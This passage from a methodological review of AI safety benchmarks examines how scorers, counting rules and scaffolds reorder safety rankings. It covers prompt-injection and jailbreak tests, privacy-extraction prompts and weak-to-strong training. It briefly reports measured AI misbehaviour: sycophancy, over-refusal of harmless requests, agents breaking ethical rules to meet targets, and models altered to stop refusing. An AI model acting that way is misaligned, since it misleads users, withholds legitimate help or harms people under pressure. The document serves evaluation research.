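The scorers used very different criteria for an unsafe answer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flagged 97% of answers to that benchmark's own prompts, because it counts almost any answer as unsafe. The other four scorers flagged about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers. The JailbreakBench scorer was the strictest about evidence, since it flags an answer only if it contains specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their rankings because a scorer that flags nearly everything can't distinguish between models.

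Changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. However, the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. They also can't tell which part of a scorer matters most, because each scorer combines a judge model with its own instructions and threshold.

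A harsher scorer can leave the ranking unchanged, for example if it adds 20 points to every model's unsafe rate. The order did stay mostly the same at the extremes. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three models altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model moved across nine places, and two other specialist models moved across six. Models in the middle of a ranking often have similar scores, so a small change can move them several places.

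Changing only the judge model seems to matter much less. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) rescored one set of safety answers with a second judge. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.86, and no model moved more than two places. Both judges classified answers as safe or unsafe in a similar way, whereas Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers ranged from flagging any answer to requiring specific harmful details. The definition of an unsafe answer may therefore matter more than which model applies it.

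### Counting rules

The rule that turns individual verdicts into a score can also change the order. In July, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what other agents did and asks whether each record is safe. About 53% of the records are unsafe. The official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

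$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi=0.527$, that value is 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe to some extent.

Unusable output causes a similar problem. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads (prompt injection). Llama-3.1-8B produced usable output in only 39% of 300 cases. If only usable output counts, it resisted 32% of the attacks and Amazon's Nova Pro resisted 60%. If unusable output counts as safe, the figures become 74% and 64%, which puts the smaller Llama model ahead. Both leads are larger than chance would explain, but counting unusable output as safe mainly rewards a model for failing to operate the tools.

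Scoring rules also reorder models on tests of ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 models on cybersecurity tests. For two pairs of very similar tasks, the model rankings had a tau of only 0.29 and 0.24, largely because some tasks gave partial credit or accepted alternative names and others didn't. In one benchmark, the software stopped recording a model's answer at the first line break, which cut off one model before it had given any answers. Fixing this raised its score by 86 points.

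### Agreement by kind of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. They ranked the models separately for each of ten harm categories and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like tau but gives more weight to large differences in rank. If a category such as privacy means the same thing in every benchmark, one benchmark's privacy ranking should be closer to another's privacy ranking than to its own rankings for other harms.

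| Average rank correlation | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed this test, all by small margins. The high correlations for fraud and adult content are also partly due to the choice of models, since any reasonable benchmark will rank models that have lost the ability to refuse near the bottom. For privacy, though, the ranking depended more on the benchmark than on the kind of harm.

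The scorers' labels differed most on borderline answers. A model asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information might explain the general risk without giving instructions. Some scorers label this unsafe, while others label an answer unsafe only if it includes usable steps. A model may also decline a request about race or politics but discuss the subject anyway, and a scorer that checks for any ethical concern may label the answer unsafe.

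### Four agent benchmarks and Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings at once. Suppose $m$ benchmarks each rank $n$ models. Add up each model's ranks to get a total $R_i$, and let $\bar R$ be the average total. Without ties,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If every benchmark gives the same order, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the rankings cancel out so that every model has the same total, W is 0. Random rankings give a W above 0 on average because some models get better totals by luck. This average is $1/m$, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks.

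W is easier to interpret as an average of the Spearman correlations between all pairs of benchmarks:

$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

In May, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found the W of 0.10 mentioned earlier. That corresponds to an average correlation of $(4\times0.10-1)/3=-0.2$.

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal rules when it has a target to meet. These are some of the scores, with higher numbers meaning less safe:

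| Unsafe score (%) | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Some pairs of models clearly change order between benchmarks. GPT-5.4 was 70 points safer than Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm but 60 points less safe on AgentDojo. With at least 50 test cases on each side, both gaps are many standard errors wide. GPT-5.4 also judged the AgentHarm answers, which could have biased the scores in its favor, but such a bias is unlikely to account for all 70 points.

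The evidence about benchmarks in general is much weaker. Llama 4 Maverick couldn't complete AgentHarm, so W comes from only 11 models. Ten of those had the same InjecAgent score of zero, so that benchmark is almost no help in ranking them. Recalculating W from the published scores gives about 0.15, or 0.19 with the standard correction for ties, and the average correlation is then close to zero. The benchmarks show no sign of agreeing whichever figure is used, but the −0.2 shouldn't be taken to mean that they favor opposite models.

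The study does not rule out modest agreement either. With 11 models and four benchmarks, the average correlation would have to exceed about 0.28 to be statistically significant. For a single pair of benchmarks and 12 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.6. The strongest correlation Li and colleagues found, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was negative (tau = −0.53, p = 0.016), but it was no longer significant after correcting for testing six pairs.

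Even a small group of models can reveal strong agreement between rankings. AgentDojo contains several simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel agency. Tau between the rankings was 0.76 to 0.92 for the four workplaces that most of the models completed. The order of the models changed little with the setting of a prompt injection attack, but it often changed completely with the kind of unsafe behavior.

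### How much of a safety score carries over

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s, estimates how well a score would generalize to other test conditions by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. Suppose model A scores 90% on a bias test and 60% on an over-refusal test, while model B scores 70% and 80%. Both average 75%, so the differences between them on each test come entirely from an interaction between model and benchmark.

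In a simplified version with $k$ benchmarks, write $v_m$ for the variance that comes from lasting differences between models and $v_{mb}$ for the variance from the interaction. The reliability of the models' average scores is

$$G=\frac{v_m}{v_m+v_{mb}/k}$$

G is close to 1 if the models would keep their relative positions on a new set of similar benchmarks, and close to 0 if their results on the present set are a poor guide to their results on another. Adding benchmarks raises G because the interactions tend to average out. If the interaction variance is 12 times the lasting variance, G is 0.25 with four benchmarks and 0.50 with 12.

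*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, first posted March 2026) applied this method to tests of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Six models answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. The study scored 60,112 answers.

The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance in the models' average scores, but only 1.9% of the variance in individual answers. The figures differ because most of the variation between individual answers comes from differences between questions, and averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of it. The 59% figure is more relevant to someone comparing models by their average scores.

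For the combined safety score, G was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from worthless to very reliable for ranking models. The interval is wide mainly because the analysis included only five models. It required complete results, and Gemini 3 Pro had no usable sycophancy result. G rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy test, and a method that could include all six models gave 0.37, but both intervals still reached zero. Collecting tens of thousands of answers can make each model's score precise, but determining whether the ranking would hold on other benchmarks requires enough models and benchmarks.

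Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight ways of running the models. Even then, about half of the variance in the combined scores would be unrelated to lasting differences between models.

The same scaffold can also raise one model's safety score and lower another's. One scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model, and combines the results. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. The scaffold usually left out the answer options when it sent questions to the copies, so part of the effect may come from turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. In a separate experiment, using open questions instead of multiple choice raised the average sycophancy score by about 20 points, although the two formats also used different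 scorers.

### Tests of the same behavior

A safety score that combines tests of different behaviors can hide agreement between the tests that measure the same thing. In September, Deniz and colleagues ranked 24 models on newly generated harmful prompts and compared the ranking with that of an existing leaderboard, aiXamine. The leaderboard's safety score showed almost no correlation with the new test (tau = −0.02, 95% interval −0.39 to 0.36).

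The leaderboard score is an average of nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the new prompts do. The other two use moderation software to check whether the model's text contains harmful language. When the average includes only the seven refusal tests, tau rises to 0.67 (0.48 to 0.84), and the share of model pairs that change order falls from half to about one in six.

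Two tests out of nine can have this much influence because the gap between two models' averages depends most on the tests where their scores differ most. In an invented example, one model scores 98% on the seven refusal tests and 42% on the two moderation tests, for an average of 85.6%. Another scores 92% on each of the nine tests and ranks higher, although it refuses fewer harmful requests.

The Qwen 3.5 models showed a similar split, refusing 98% to 99% of the new harmful prompts but scoring only about 42% on one of the moderation tests. Deniz and colleagues attribute the low score to these models' short refusals, though it isn't obvious why less text should look more harmful. Five Qwen models took the bottom five places on the leaderboard but finished in the top six on the new prompts. Without those five, the published scores give a tau of about 0.26 between the leaderboard average and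 the new test, so much of the disagreement comes from one family of models.

Mixing behaviors in one average can scramble a safety ranking, but whether it does depends on the models and on how much their scores vary on each test. HELM Safety, another leaderboard, combines refusal tests with tests of bias and over-refusal, and it shares ten models with the study by Deniz and colleagues. They describe the HELM result as another case of mixed behaviors hiding agreement, but HELM's full average agreed slightly better with the new prompts (tau = 0.60) than its refusal tests alone did (0.51). On the same ten models, which include none from the Qwen family, even the original leaderboard's average had a tau of 0.47.

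Again, models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

Even tests that seem to measure the same behavior can rank models differently when the wording changes. Deniz and colleagues placed invented personal details in legal and medical documents and tried to extract them with six kinds of request. When asked to paraphrase a document, Claude 4.5 leaked the details 56% of the time and GPT-5 93%. When the request looked like a database query, Claude 4.5 leaked them 8% of the time and GPT-5 never did. Each kind of request had several hundred prompts, so the reversal isn't the result of a small sample. A claim that one of these models protects privacy better would need to specify the kind of request.

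Wang and colleagues found better agreement between two tests of harmful compliance, AgentHarm and a separate test that disguises harmful requests in three ways. Across 19 models, the rank correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' scores on two knowledge tests. The interval, which allows for similarities between models from the same developer, runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the agreement could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. The interval would extend below zero if two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm had scored as very safe. InjecAgent, which measures a different behavior, had a correlation of only 0.21 with the disguised-request test.

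### A trade-off that disappeared

Testing only a few models can also produce spurious disagreements between benchmarks. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model correctly labels safe. This suggested that models that refused to do harm were also too quick to see danger in harmless behavior. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

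The first result was never strong evidence. With seven models, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.79, positive or negative, to be statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between the same R-Judge measure and general knowledge also weakened, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

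Eighteen models are still too few to rule out a relationship, since true correlations from about −0.5 to 0.5 would fit the data. The measured correlation also depends on which developers are included, ranging from −0.22 to 0.39 when one is left out at a time.

In the larger group of models, the trade-off disappeared, but the rankings still differed. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but correctly recognized only 4% of safe records, the lowest share. A shortage of test questions can't explain the differences, because each benchmark's ranking barely changed when Wang and colleagues resampled its questions. The rankings may differ partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favors a small model that struggles to use tools.

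## How often do rankings flip, and why?

Clear ranking flips occur, but ties are much more common. Of 17 studies that compare two methods in at least two domains, three show a flip, three show the same order throughout, and 11 have a tie in at least one domain. Researchers can usually tell the possible causes of a flip apart by changing one part of the comparison at a time.

### The counting rule

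Each study contributes one pair of methods, compared in at least two domains with the same setup, except that the training data and scorer may differ where the domains require it. For example, a program can check arithmetic but not a conversation. A pair counts as a flip if each method has a statistically significant lead in at least one domain, after correction for multiple comparisons. It counts as "same order" if the same method has a significant lead in every domain. In all other pairs, the methods tie in at least one domain, meaning that neither has a significant lead there.

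Choosing each pair of techniques after seeing the results would make flips easy to find, so the count compares PPO (or its relative GRPO) with DPO wherever a study tested both, and otherwise DPO with KTO. For debate and refusal training, it compares the study's main method with its main rival. Two studies tested none of these pairs, so their rows use the closest comparison available. If a study used several models, its row gives the most common result, and an even split counts as a tie.

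| Family | Study | Methods | Domains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | Xu and colleagues | PPO, DPO | Helpful dialogue, safety dialogue | Same order |
| | Ivison and colleagues | PPO, DPO | Coding, truthfulness and four others | Tie |
| | Lanchantin and colleagues | GRPO, online DPO | Mathematics, instruction following | Tie |
| | Spangher and colleagues | PPO, DPO | Summaries, dialogue | Same order |
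| | Janiak and colleagues | PPO, DPO | Ordinary questions, harmful requests | Flip |
| | Li | GRPO, DPO | Grade-school and competition mathematics | Tie |
| | Saeidi and colleagues | DPO, KTO | Arithmetic, truthfulness, chat | Tie |
| | Gorbatovski and colleagues | Pairwise losses, pointwise losses | Chat, summaries | Tie |
| | Alami and colleagues | DPO, KTO | Four kinds of disguised request | Flip |
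| Debate | Kenton and colleagues | Debate, assigned consultancy | Hidden text, text with nothing hidden | Same order |
| | Elasky and colleagues | Debate, open consultancy | Code, mathematics | Tie |
| | Arcadia Alignment | Critique with a reply, critique without | Coding, puzzles, formal proofs | Tie |
| Refusal training | Zou and colleagues | Circuit breakers, R2D2 | Reworded requests, requests in Thai and others | Flip |
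| | Yu and colleagues | ReFAT, ordinary refusal training | Plain and reworded requests | Tie |
| | Wang, Qin and colleagues | Reasoning, plain refusals | Plain and disguised requests | Tie |
| | Yuan and colleagues | Safe completion, refusal training | Malicious and dual-use requests | Tie |
| | Coalson and Hong | Fail-closed, LAT | Six attacks | Tie |

| | Flip | Tie somewhere | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|
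| Preference optimization | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Debate | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal training | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 3 | 11 | 3 |

The count leaves out single-domain studies and comparisons between finished models. It also leaves out Xu and colleagues' programming tasks, which used a larger model than their dialogue tasks.

One technique can be the better choice even when it ties with another in one domain. Reasoning clearly beat plain refusals on disguised requests and never did worse on undisguised ones. The row counts as a tie only because the larger refusal-trained model already answered so few undisguised requests that reasoning had almost no room to improve on it.

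### Why 3 in 17 is not a general rate

Even if these 17 studies were a random sample of all such comparisons, the 95% interval for the share of flips would be 4% to 43%. Among the six pairs with a clear result, half flip, with an interval of 12% to 88%.

Researchers choose their own tests, so the sample is not random. A team introducing a method has reason to pick tests where the method does well, which hides flips. A team studying unstable rankings has a more interesting paper if it finds flips. Testing more domains also creates more opportunities for a flip, so a paper with six attacks has more than a paper with two tasks.

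The number of studies with a flip also depends on which pairs of techniques are compared. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of Kenton and colleagues' text tasks, but the ranking of debate and no help flipped when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge. The ranking of Coalson and Hong's fail-closed method and LAT flipped on one of five base models. Counting flips between any pair on any model would raise the total from three studies to at least five.

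Many papers also omit error bars, so some of these results rely on sampling error estimated from the number of test questions. Xu and colleagues' dialogue results, for example, count as clear only if each test had at least about 190 prompts. Even fewer papers repeat their training runs. Alami and colleagues trained one model per method, so their flip might not appear in a second run. Some of the ties may be flips that the tests were too small to detect.

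### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate tries to improve a weak judge's verdicts. Another approach accepts that the verdicts will contain mistakes and asks whether a strong model can learn the right behavior from them anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer:

1. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples.
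2. They trained a strong model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to estimate the best score it could reach, the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches the weak model has a PGR of zero.

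The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The experiments covered three domains. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In chess, the model looked for the best move in a puzzle. In reward modeling, it predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

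Students almost always beat their supervisors, even without any special technique. Burns and colleagues then tried three remedies for the remaining gap.

The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor. Let $f_w$ be the weak model's probability that the answer is yes, and $\hat f$ the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains toward the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w+\alpha\,\hat f$$

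The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the weak model assigns yes a probability of 0.4 and the student's own answer is yes, the target becomes $0.25\times0.4+0.75\times1=0.85$.

In bootstrapping, the weak model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a still larger one, and so on up to the strongest. Generative fine-tuning first trains the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without showing it which answers people preferred.

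| | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | PGR about 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | PGR near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size | PGR about 10% |
| Confidence loss | PGR nearly 80% with the same two models | – | – |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain | Clear gain, especially for larger students | No gain |
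| Generative fine-tuning | – | – | PGR 10 to 20 points higher |

A different remedy helped most in each domain, but this is not a ranking flip, because some combinations have no reported result (marked with dashes) and no remedy clearly helped in one domain but did harm in another. Under the counting rule, bootstrapping and training on weak labels alone would tie in at least one domain.

How well the confidence loss worked also depended on model size. It did slightly worse than plain training on weak labels for smaller students, but much better when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

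### What later studies found

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The number of wins seems to be stronger evidence, since 16 or more out of 21 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The loss may therefore help on most datasets but hurt enough on the others to make the average uncertain. This is consistent with the original result, because Burns and colleagues also saw little effect with models of about these sizes.

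In the mathematical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the correct answers, no matter how much data it gets, because the labels' systematic errors remain.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence loss with plain training on weak labels in reward modeling. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset and tested it on both that dataset and Anthropic Helpful. Plain training scored higher on HelpSteer3 (75.7% to 71.9%), but the confidence loss scored higher on Anthropic Helpful (61.0% to 54.4%).

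Both gaps are larger than the variation across three training seeds. But HelpSteer3 has only 915 test questions, so an unpaired test for a flip gives a p-value of about 0.04, before correcting for the 12 combinations of model family and training set. With Qwen models, the confidence loss was slightly ahead on HelpSteer3 and slightly behind on Anthropic Helpful, the opposite of the Llama result. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the two methods fell short of models trained on correct labels by almost the same amount.

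Methods found through a long search can also fail to transfer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. Using data on which chat answers people prefer, they reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four existing methods that two researchers had tuned for a week. The agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse than its weak supervisor on code.

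### Distance from the training data

One method may do better on data like its training set and another on unfamiliar data, as in Le and colleagues' results for a third method, SEAM. In SEAM, the strong model writes out reasons for preferring each answer, and the weak model then chooses the label.

| Lead of plain training over SEAM (points) | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
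| Llama, trained on HelpSteer3 | +17.4 | −8.5 |
| Llama, trained on Anthropic Helpful | +10.6 | +16.2 |
| Qwen, trained on HelpSteer3 | +8.5 | −8.2 |
| Qwen, trained on Anthropic Helpful | +5.0 | +3.9 |

A study that trained only on HelpSteer3 would find a flip in both model families, far larger than chance would explain. But its results wouldn't show whether SEAM is better at judging the answers in Anthropic Helpful or better on unfamiliar data in general. Training on each dataset and testing on both distinguishes between these explanations.

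Plain training's average lead depends on both the test domain and how far that domain is from the training data. With Llama, the lead is 15.7 points larger on the dataset used for training than on the other one, and 10.2 points larger on HelpSteer3 than on Anthropic Helpful, whichever dataset the model trained on. With Qwen, these differences are 7.8 and 9.0 points.

HelpSteer3 prompts are more than three times as long on average, and the two datasets use different labeling methods, so this experiment doesn't show which difference between the datasets matters. The weak labels aren't the main cause of poor transfer, since even models trained on correct labels from one dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower on another dataset than models trained on that dataset.

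Li's study has only half of this design, because Li trained all the models on GSM8K problems. Li concludes that the choice of method doesn't matter outside the training data. But without models trained on the other tasks, the results could also mean that GSM8K separates methods better than the general tests do.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

If every method scores close to 100% or close to zero, a test can't show which is better. EleutherAI had to discard four of its 25 datasets because the weak model, the student and the ceiling all had nearly perfect scores. The same problem affects refusal tests on plain harmful requests. If a base model answers 3 of 200 requests, the test can't show that even a method that answers none is an improvement.

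To check for this, researchers can compare the spread with the sampling error. If the spread is no larger than chance would produce, they can sort the questions by difficulty and compare the methods on the medium ones. Burns and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably answered it correctly. The models used for sorting should not be the ones under comparison, because selecting questions that one method gets wrong would create a difference where none exists.

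If the ranking is the same in both domains on questions of medium difficulty, the apparent flip came from tests that were too easy or too hard. If each method still clearly leads in one domain, the flip has another cause.

### An assumption that holds in only one domain

Many methods depend on conditions that hold for some tasks but not others. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents' second method failed on code because it relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. A similar problem may explain why one of the agents' best methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was within the noise. That method relied on the untrained model having clear preferences, and its preferences on this data were weak.

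The confidence loss depends on knowing roughly what share of the answers should be yes. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as yes. If only 10% of the correct answers were yes, that threshold would give the wrong answer for at least 40% of the batch, so the researchers would have to adjust it to the expected share.

Bootstrapping relies on small steps losing less than one large step. In chess, the PGR fell as the student grew relative to its supervisor, so smaller steps helped. In the other two domains, the PGR rose or stayed about the same, so bootstrapping had little to improve.

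Researchers can test such an explanation by measuring the assumed quantity in each domain and then changing it. For the agents' second method, they could replace some of the strong model's correct initial predictions on mathematics with wrong ones until its predictions there were no more accurate than those on code. If the method then failed on mathematics too, poor initial predictions would be enough to explain the failure on code. Elasky and colleagues ran a similar test by giving the same debates to a stronger judge, and the advantage of debate nearly disappeared.

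### Formatting and scoring

A scorer may reward one method's style in one domain and penalize it in another. This explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can save the answers and rescore them with a different scorer without training anything. If the ranking of the methods changes, the scorer caused the flip.

Li scored the models under two rules and found that the effect of formatting varied with model size. At 7 billion parameters, formatting explained part of SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning. It can't explain SimPO's large deficit at 1.5 billion, because there the two rules gave scores within 1.4 points of each other.

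*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored the same answers from six models with 12 versions of a judge's instructions. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Most reversals were among the middle four models, and the safest and least safe models almost never changed rank. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern with more varied scorers.

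The judge's instructions mattered much more for some kinds of request than for others. On copyright requests, the share of answers judged harmful changed by 39.6 percentage points between the most lenient and the strictest instructions. A measured difference between copyright requests and another kind of harm could therefore come mainly from the judge's instructions.

### Different behaviors in one average

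Two benchmarks with the same name can measure different mixtures of behavior. If those mixtures lie on opposite sides of the break-even weight, a different method ranks first on each benchmark, even though neither method's behavior changes.

Researchers can tell whether a ranking flipped because two benchmarks weight behaviors differently by scoring each behavior separately. If method A is better at refusing harmful requests on both benchmarks, and method B is better at answering harmless ones on both, the weights caused the reversal in the average scores. Researchers can confirm this by applying the same weights to both benchmarks, which should produce the same ranking on each.

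Separate scores are especially important for agents, since Li and colleagues found no sign of agreement among the four agent benchmarks they compared. Wang and colleagues found no common factor behind five benchmark scores, although 18 models are too few to rule one out.

### Changes in setup that look like domain effects

Changing the model size, the tuning or the baseline can reverse a ranking within a single domain. If one of these changes along with the domain, a researcher can't tell which change caused the reversal.

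If PPO had won Xu and colleagues' programming tasks and DPO their dialogue tasks, the cause could have been either the task or the larger models used for programming. Running both methods on both tasks at both model sizes would separate these explanations. A domain effect would flip the ranking between tasks at a fixed size, while a size effect would flip it between sizes on the same task. SimPO's rise from last to first on GSM8K was a flip between model sizes.

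Poor tuning is harder to detect because it may hurt a method mainly in one domain, as it did with Xu and colleagues' PPO in programming. To check for this, researchers can give each method the same number of tuning runs in each domain and plot its best score against the number of runs. If the losing method's score is still rising at the last run, the ranking may reflect the tuning more than the task.

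A weak baseline can also make a ranking look more stable than it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites three experiments in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, but all three used assigned consultancy. On Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, switching to open consultancy reversed the ranking.

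## How should a claim about a safety method be tested and worded?

Researchers who claim that one safety method beats another should name the test domain, the model, the baseline and the scorer, because changing any of these can change which method scores higher. To make a broader claim, they need results from more domains and models, preferably ones they chose before seeing any scores.

### Broader claims need broader evidence

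*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a fairly small step from that score to the conclusion that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert requires much more evidence, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

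A claim about a safety method can concern a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. The attack success rate on reworded requests is a criterion, while safety is a construct. To support a claim about a criterion, researchers must show that their questions cover the domain and that the result holds in the conditions the claim refers to. A claim about a construct also requires evidence that the score agrees with other measures of the same thing and doesn't just track something else, such as general ability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise explains that more general conclusions need stronger assumptions, which take more evidence to support.

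Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that helps locate where a measurement goes wrong. It has four levels, which are the broad idea (such as harmful compliance), an explicit definition of it, the instrument (such as the prompts and scoring rules) and the resulting score. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared started from similar company policies but defined an unsafe answer very differently, so much of the disagreement between the benchmarks arose between the broad idea and the instrument. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument that works in one context needs checking again in another. For example, a scorer that agrees with human reviewers on English conversations may not agree with them on Thai ones.

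### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether two techniques really changed rank between benchmarks or performed about equally on both.

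The review covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so papers that introduce training methods may do better or worse. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the arithmetic test in many of the comparisons of DPO variants, as a worked example. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but want more justification for treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning. They also warn about strict answer formats, which 21% of the benchmarks required, and recommend testing formatting separately and letting the model retry. This would have helped separate arithmetic from formatting in Li's experiments.

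### What official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), released in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The document tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim. It also tells them to score every model with the same criteria and graders, and to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

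That document leaves out much of what a comparison of safety methods needs. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes refusal testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, the extent to which AI improves people's ability to do a task. It is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

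### Eight rules for comparing methods

| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Name the domain, model, baseline and scorer in the claim | Published sources, except for the baseline |
| Choose the domains before seeing results, based on the intended use | Published sources |
| Include a domain where the method's own theory predicts failure | Proposed here |
| Give every method the same tuning budget and several seeds | Proposed here |
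| Repeat the scoring with a second scorer | Proposed here |
| Publish a score and an interval for each domain | Published sources |
| Test whether the ranking really changes between domains | Proposed here, using an existing test |
| Give the break-even weight beside any average | Proposed here |

The first rule extends a recommendation by Wang and colleagues to report every safety score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. The list should include the baseline because the result can depend on it. For example, debate beat assigned consultancy but lost to open consultancy on the same hidden-text tasks.

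### Planning the comparison

A team that picks its test domains after seeing the scores can nearly always find some where its method scores best. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing, where feasible. The intended use should determine the domains. The developers of a banking assistant, for instance, could list the kinds of requests it will receive, including attacks and harmless questions about fraud, and draw test prompts from each kind.

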